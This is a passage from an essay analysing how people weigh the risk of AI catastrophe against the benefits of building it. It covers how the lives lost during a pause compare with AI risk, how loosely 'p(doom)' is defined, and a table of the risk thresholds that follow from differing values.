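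The reader whose old estimate Barnett had used agreed with Barnett's arithmetic if future lives count for nothing. But he expected a real pause to reduce the risk by more than 1 percentage point a year. He also thought some policies would be better than a complete stop because they could keep many of the benefits of a pause while letting medical research improve. If other medical tools could save half of the 680 million during the pause, its death toll would fall by half.

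The reader was in his mid-twenties and thought he was unlikely to die of ordinary causes over the next twenty years. Barnett pointed out that an American man of 25 has about a 4.3 per cent chance of dying before he is 45. The reader admitted that this was higher than he had thought, but put his chance of dying because of AI higher still. Barnett asked whether he had any old relatives he cared about. A pause could be worthwhile for the reader but not for his grandmother, even if they agreed about the risk and both thought AI successors were worthless.

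### What "p(doom)" leaves out

People often summarise their view of AI in one number, *p(doom)*, the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. The word "doom" has no agreed meaning. Bostrom's 2026 paper uses it for human extinction, while Barnett's account of existential risk from AI also includes humans surviving without power. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that AI takes over, and that it would kill everyone in half of those cases. Her p(doom) could be 20 per cent or 10 per cent, depending on the definition. A successionist with the same expectations might say zero, because he wouldn't call either outcome doom.

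People also leave out the conditions behind their risk estimates. One person's figure may be for this decade and another's for all time. One person may assume that companies continue at full speed, while another allows for the chance that governments stop them. Someone who says 5 per cent because he expects a treaty may be more worried about AI than someone who says 10 per cent and expects no treaty.

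Even if everyone meant the same thing by the number, we could not tell from it what they wanted to do. Suppose six people discuss a 15 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone and take over, use the same definition, and have to choose between building now and refusing. The first four put b at 0.9.

| Person's reason for tolerating risk | Tolerable risk | Choice if p(doom) is 15% | What might change it |
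|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond AI's ordinary benefits; expects successors to be worthless (s = 0) | 10% | Refuse | Better evidence that AI is safe |
| Thinks successors would be half as good as humans (s = 0.5) | 20% | Build | Evidence that successors would feel nothing |
| Thinks successors would be as good as humans (s = 1) | No limit | Build | The same evidence, or a belief that people have a right not to be replaced |
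| Thinks the true risk is only 1%, and successors would be worthless (s = 0) | 10% | Build, because he rejects the 15% | Evidence that the risk really is 15% |
| Cares only about living people and expects 1,400-year lives, as in Bostrom's simplest case | 97% | Build | A treatment for ageing that doesn't need superintelligence |
| Cares about wealth with γ at 2 and expects no longer lives, as in Jones's model | 4.9% | Refuse | Evidence that AI would halve the death rate, which raises the limit to 29% |
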